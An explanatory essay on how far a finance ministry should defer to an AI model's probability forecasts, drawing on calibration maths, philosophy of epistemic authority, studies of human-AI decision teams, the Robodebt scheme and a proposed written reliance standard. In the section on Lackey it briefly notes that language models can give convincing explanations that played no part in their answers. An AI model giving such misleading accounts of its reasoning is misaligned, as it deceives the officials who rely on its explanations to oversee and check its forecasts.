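Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Spiro compared the community's forecast just before the launch with its forecast about three months later. The forecasts had moved towards both the models' answers and the truth. After allowing for the movement towards the truth, the community moved about 0.2 points towards the models for every 10 points that separated them, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 0.7.

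This is only weak evidence against transmission, because the test had just a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and the models' answers came from later systems than the one people could consult in early 2023. Spiro's comparison of human and model errors by topic is weaker still, because it rests on five topics. Before ChatGPT, people and models tended to err on the same topics, which fits the idea that models learned their biases from human writing.

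People make similar errors too, as the inflation forecasts for 2021 showed, but an institution can choose sources whose errors are less alike. Averaging two equally accurate, unbiased forecasts reduces the average squared error by (1 − *ρ*)/2, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Adding a second AI model's forecast with a correlation of 0.77 reduces it by about 12%, while adding a regional office's forecast with a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it by 40%. More data would let the ministry measure these correlations on its own questions, but it wouldn't make the models less alike.

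## Deciding how far to defer

An institution that has tested a model still has to decide how much weight to give the model's answers. The finance ministry should make its support payment if the risk of high unemployment is above 20%. The AI model's estimate of that risk is 30% and a statistical model's is 12%, and the ministry also has a letter from the regional office. It could use the AI model's estimate in five ways.

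| Choice | What the ministry does this quarter |
|---|---|
| Ignore the AI model | Goes by the 12% and withholds the payment |
| Treat it as one adviser | Weighs the 30% against the 12% and the letter, and could decide either way |
| Average it with the other forecast | Takes the midpoint, 21%, and pays |
| Follow it unless a stated exception applies | Pays, unless the letter contains, say, an important fact that the model's file lacks |
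| Follow it always | Pays |

### When a model's probability should become one's own

Full deference has an exact condition. An official should adopt the model's figure if, for every figure *x*,

P(event | the model gives *x*) = *x*

So if all the official learns is that the model gives 30%, the official's own probability should be 30%. A well-calibrated record on similar questions is the main evidence for this. An official who holds other evidence, *E*, needs a stronger condition:

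P(event | the model gives *x*, and *E*) = *x*

This fails when *E* is relevant to the event and the model doesn't have it. Suppose the regional office knows that a large employer has privately renewed its lease, and that such renewals are half as common in regions where unemployment later passes 6% as in other regions. The model's 30% means odds of 30 to 70. Halving them gives 15 to 70, or a probability of 17.6%, which is below the threshold. But if the renewal was already in the model's file, the same adjustment would count it twice.

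The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a stronger kind of deference. According to Lackey (2018) in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, she holds that an authority's word replaces a person's other reasons instead of being weighed with them, much as a driver stops at a red light without weighing the law against being in a hurry. This is rational if the person conscientiously judges that believing the authority is more likely to lead to the truth than working the question out alone. According to *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zagzebski allows objects and even strategies to be authorities, so a language model could presumably qualify.

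The main argument for this view comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do, and I give its opinion extra weight but sometimes stick to my own. My error rate equals the authority's when I follow it and stays at my own higher level when I don't, so I can match the authority only by always following it. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green only about 75% of the time, so they are right 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

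Lackey replies that authorities sometimes say absurd things, and that people can recognise an absurdity only by using the background knowledge that the authority's word was supposed to replace. If two authorities disagree, someone who is not allowed to weigh evidence has no way to choose between them. People who stop gathering evidence also have no other evidence to use if they lose faith in the authority, as would a ministry that had stopped commissioning other estimates. Lackey also argues that people would have a better record if they followed an authority except when certain it was wrong than if they always followed it. Lackey concludes that experts are advisers, whose testimony people should always weigh with their other evidence.

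Raz's argument assumes that "there is no other relevant information available", which is roughly the condition under which the second formula holds. It therefore supports deference by officials who have nothing to add. Lackey's exception improves the record only if people's certainty is a good guide to when the authority is wrong, which experiments can test. Lackey also suggests judging advisers partly by how well they explain themselves, but this is risky with language models because they can write convincing reasons that had no effect on their answers.

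### What an error near the threshold costs

Suppose the model gives a 15% chance that unemployment will pass 6% in cases where it actually does so 25% of the time. The ministry withholds the payment and loses an average of 25 million per case. Paying would have cost 20 million, so the error costs 5 million per case.

In general, a forecast on the wrong side of the threshold costs 100 × |*q* − 0.2| million on average, where *q* is the true frequency. This loss is the same for any forecast on that side. If the model had given 5% instead of 15%, its Brier score would have been worse, but the ministry would have lost the same 5 million. A forecast on the right side costs nothing extra, however inaccurate it is.

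A model with a better average score can therefore be worse to follow. Suppose the ministry has 100 cases, and the true frequency is 25% for half of them and 70% for the other half.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast where the true frequency is 25% | 15% | 25% |
| Forecast where the true frequency is 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Amount added to the Brier score by these errors | 0.005 | 0.020 |
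| Avoidable cost | 250 million | None |

Model B's errors add four times as much to its Brier score, but they never change a decision. The ministry should therefore check calibration separately for forecasts between about 10% and 30%. This will take time, because even with 100 independent forecasts of 15%, the ministry could estimate the true frequency only to within about 7 percentage points.

If the record suggests that the model is rarely more than 10 points out, a forecast of 3% or 45% is very unlikely to put the ministry on the wrong side of the threshold. Officials can follow those forecasts and spend their time on the ones between 10% and 30%.

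### How well people overrule models

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with formulas since the 1950s. Paul Meehl, whose broken-leg case is the classic reason to override a formula, reviewed about twenty such studies in 1954. He found that formulas did at least as well as clinicians in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and that clinicians were substantially better in only a small minority of studies.

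Researchers disagreed about whether people trust algorithms too little or too much. Experiments published in 2015 popularised the idea of "algorithm aversion", but Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. Both findings can be true, and an institution mostly needs to know whether people reject the advice they should reject.

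In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American bail judges who can overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm, and most did no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. So some people do have the judgement that Lackey's exception requires, but a rule that lets every official override at will mostly gives the power to people who lack it.

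People also accept advice they should reject. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers invented the system and its errors, so these figures don't predict what happens in a clinic. Still, a ministry whose model starts with a run of good forecasts is in a similar position to those radiologists after the first ten images.

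Better models can make this worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters given a higher-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than those given a deliberately imperfect one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which advice sharply reduced the share of people who declined to judge. Paying participants for accuracy made them more willing to decline and to override the advice, but they still declined less often than people without advice.

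*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, combining 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the researchers' earlier analysis, in which people alone were right 55% of the time, people with AI 69% and the AI alone 73%.

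The earlier analysis, published in 2024 and mostly about older kinds of AI, found that the effect of combining people with AI depends on which is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, and did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. The earlier analysis found no overall gain or loss in its studies from 2022 and 2023, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), but the new analysis finds a loss again.

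The comparison is somewhat biased against the combination, because an institution has to choose between the person and the AI before it knows which will do better, while researchers identify the better one afterwards, when luck may have raised its score. AI agents also carried out the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But individual trials have found similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

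### Asking people before they see the answer

One remedy is to keep the person's judgement separate from the model's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using the same AI. In the usual method, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the other, a person and the AI judge the case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this method using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, false headlines and rearrest. It was more accurate than the usual method in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

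The gain comes from how each method settles disagreements. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in about 21% of cases, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13%. Under the usual method, people who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own view, adopting correct advice 34% of the time and rejecting wrong advice 80% of the time. Tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and rejected its answer 47% of the time when it was wrong. Per 100 cases, the usual method settles about 17.5 of the 34 disagreements correctly (0.34 × 21 + 0.80 × 13), and the tiebreaker settles about 21.

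Always following the AI would also settle 21 of the 34 correctly. On these averages, the tiebreaker method is about as accurate as full deference. Its advantage is that at least one person has independently reached every decision. It takes more work, because between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person. It also did worse than AI advice with explanations in some tests where people alone were barely better than chance.

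*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models another way advice can fail. If a person and an AI rely on much of the same information, the person may treat the AI's answer as independent confirmation and become too confident. In the model, when the overlap is large enough, a person with AI help is never the best choice, so either the person or the AI should decide alone. An official who has read the same file as the AI model is probably close to this case, while staff in the regional office, who know things nobody has written down, are further from it.

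### What a weaker forecaster can add

An AI model that forecasts less accurately than an institution's existing source can still improve the institution's forecasts. Suppose a statistical model puts the chance of unemployment passing 6% at 12%, an AI model puts it at 30%, and unemployment passes 6% in 18% of such cases. The AI model is 12 points too high and the statistical model 6 points too low, but moving the forecast a third of the way from 12% to 30% gives the correct 18%.

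Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derive the best weight for the second forecast. If *g* is the existing forecast, *f* the language model's, *y* the outcome (1 or 0) and E the average, the weight is

E[(*f* − *g*)(*y* − *g*)] / E[(*f* − *g*)²]

In the example, the weight is (0.18 × 0.06)/0.18², or one third. The weight is positive if the existing forecast tends to be too low when the language model's forecast is higher, and too high when the language model's forecast is lower. If the language model's disagreements are unrelated to the existing forecast's errors, the weight is zero.

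The researchers tested this on 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a market, a forecasting crowd or a statistical model. The best of four open language models, working without search, had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts. But combining all the sources improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35%, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 4.9%. The language models' combined weight averaged 0.20 in the markets and crowds with the fewest participants and 0.03 in those with the most. On 520 questions about statistical series and similar data, which are closer to the ministry's questions, the combination improved the Brier score from 0.174 to 0.169.

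Language models also contributed about half as much when they were shown the existing forecast first. Their stated confidence was no better than chance at predicting when they would beat it, but their past record was a moderately useful guide.

The ministry should pay only if it gives the AI model a weight above 0.44. An equal average gives 21%, but a weight of 0.2 on the model gives 15.6%, so equal weighting is a strong assumption to make without a track record. The study's weights may be too low for today's best systems, because it used fairly small models without search. Its forecasts were also retrospective, and on 1,173 later questions the improvement was no longer statistically significant. Tiwari and colleagues add that a better Brier score does not establish that decisions improve, as the two models in the threshold example show.

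### The case for more deference and the case for less

People who want institutions to defer more argue that human discretion is also a decision rule, but an unwritten and untested one. An institution can inspect a model's errors and correct them for everyone at once, which it can't do with many officials' individual judgements. Discretion can also be unfair. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites research that links departures from an algorithm's recommendations to longer sentences for Black convicts. For some routine forecasts, people may have little to add. In a large retail experiment cited in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), fully automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the forecast period was short.

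People who want less deference argue that a public body owes people more than accuracy. Someone has to answer for a decision, and Berger and colleagues note that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be legally and ethically accountable. A person who loses a benefit is entitled to know the actual reason for the decision, and a language model's explanation may not include it. An appeal also requires someone with the power to reach a different decision. These objections would apply even if the model made fewer mistakes than any official.

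However, a signature doesn't guarantee accountability. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright measured the effect of recommendations on bail judges, who received them in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The results are consistent with the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. One such consequence is blame, since a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice can point to the advice if the release goes wrong.

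The case for deferring more seems stronger for the regional payment, because the ministry isn't accusing anyone and a minister can defend the rule itself in parliament. A benefits office must at least give reasons and hear appeals, however accurate the model has been. The office could still let a model make the first decision, as long as a person with real authority reviews any case on request. But that works only if people use the appeals and the office learns from them.

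### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to claim money back from people who had received welfare payments. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the official inquiry's description of the scheme as a rigid "system of business rules". Although Robodebt was not a language model, it shows what can happen when an institution follows an automated judgement that people can't effectively challenge.

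The scheme took a person's income for a year or part of a year from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights in that period. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their average income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme would record them as earning that much in every fortnight on benefits and owing money, although they earned nothing in those fortnights.

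In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), law professor Terry Carney explains that the department's own data showed stable fortnightly earnings for only 7% of the people concerned. Robodebt raised 794,000 false and unlawful debts against about 526,000 people and cost public revenue A$1.751 billion. Checking ten randomly chosen debts against payslips would very probably have exposed the fault.

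Australia had several bodies that could have stopped the robodebt scheme. A tribunal ruled against it 220 times. The government never appealed, because an appeal would have made the rulings public, and it didn't tell all the tribunal's members about them. Only about 400 debts, or 0.05% of the total, reached the tribunal. Counting adverse rulings as errors would have given an error rate of 0.03%, even though the method was unlawful throughout. The ombudsman and other watchdogs were no more effective, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the scheme continued until November 2019, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes. About 125,000 people are due to share A$475 million in compensation by the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt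 victims to be tax free*.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review, that departments explain the process in plain language, and that they make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a bill introduced by an independent member in September 2026 contains similar safeguards and would also generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements.

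Publishing the rules would have helped with Robodebt, because anyone who read the averaging rule could see what was wrong with it. It would help less with a language model, because its billions of parameters don't form readable rules. To assess a model, independent experts need access to the prompts, the files and the record of forecasts and outcomes, and permission to run their own tests.

### A written standard

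Before it sees the forecasts, an institution should decide how far it will defer and write down the terms. The table gives a possible standard for the finance ministry's support payment, assuming the payment covers ten regions. The numbers are suggestions.

| Item | The ministry's terms |
|---|---|
| Question class | The probability that unemployment in a named region will exceed 6% within a year. Questions about what a policy would change are outside the class. |
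| Comparison forecaster | The statistical model and the base rate. Nobody shows the AI model either figure. |
| Minimum live record | 150 resolved forecasts, with a separate report on those between 10% and 30%. Until then the AI model is only an adviser. |
| Error costs | 20 million for an unneeded payment and 80 million for a missed one (the 100 million loss minus the saved payment), which gives the 20% threshold. |
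| Permitted exceptions | A named fact that is missing from the model's file and could move the forecast across 20%. |
| Retesting | After any change to the model, prompt or search tool, officials repeat the tests of wording and of relevant factors. The AI model goes back to being an adviser until the new version has its own record. |
| Result that ends reliance | Unemployment passes 6% in six or more of any 25 consecutive cases in which the ministry withheld payment on the model's advice. |

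The figure of 150 comes from Tiwari and colleagues, whose system leaves the existing forecast unchanged until it has that many resolved questions. They chose it as a fixed rule and did not show that it is the best number. Ten regions produce 40 forecasts a year, so building the record would take nearly five years, including the wait for the last outcomes. The ministry is unlikely to keep the model that long. Under this rule, the AI model would most likely remain an adviser on the annual payment, but the ministry could come to give it more weight on monthly questions, which it would treat as a separate class.

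An official who wants to use an exception should first add the missing fact to the file and run the model again, which may settle the matter. If the official still disagrees with the model, a second official should judge the case without seeing the model's answer or the first official's. The ministry should record every override with its reason and the official's own probability. Because the payment doesn't affect unemployment, the ministry can later calculate whether each override saved or lost money, and withdraw the kinds of exception that lose money. It may also find that a few officials override well, as a tenth of the bail judges did. But each official will have made only a handful of overrides, so some of those who seem to override well will just have been lucky.

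The rule in the last row is based on the costs. Six losses in 25 unpaid cases cost 600 million, while paying every time would have cost 500 million. If the cases are independent, six or more losses will occur about 3% of the time when the true risk in each case is 10%, and about 62% of the time when it is 25%. One batch would therefore, more often than not, expose a model that is badly wrong near the threshold. A national downturn could also trigger the rule by hitting many regions at once, but officials should be checking the model then anyway. The ministry should have an office that doesn't run the model count the losses, and give that office the power to suspend it. In Robodebt, the government that received the 220 adverse rulings was also counting on the scheme for savings.
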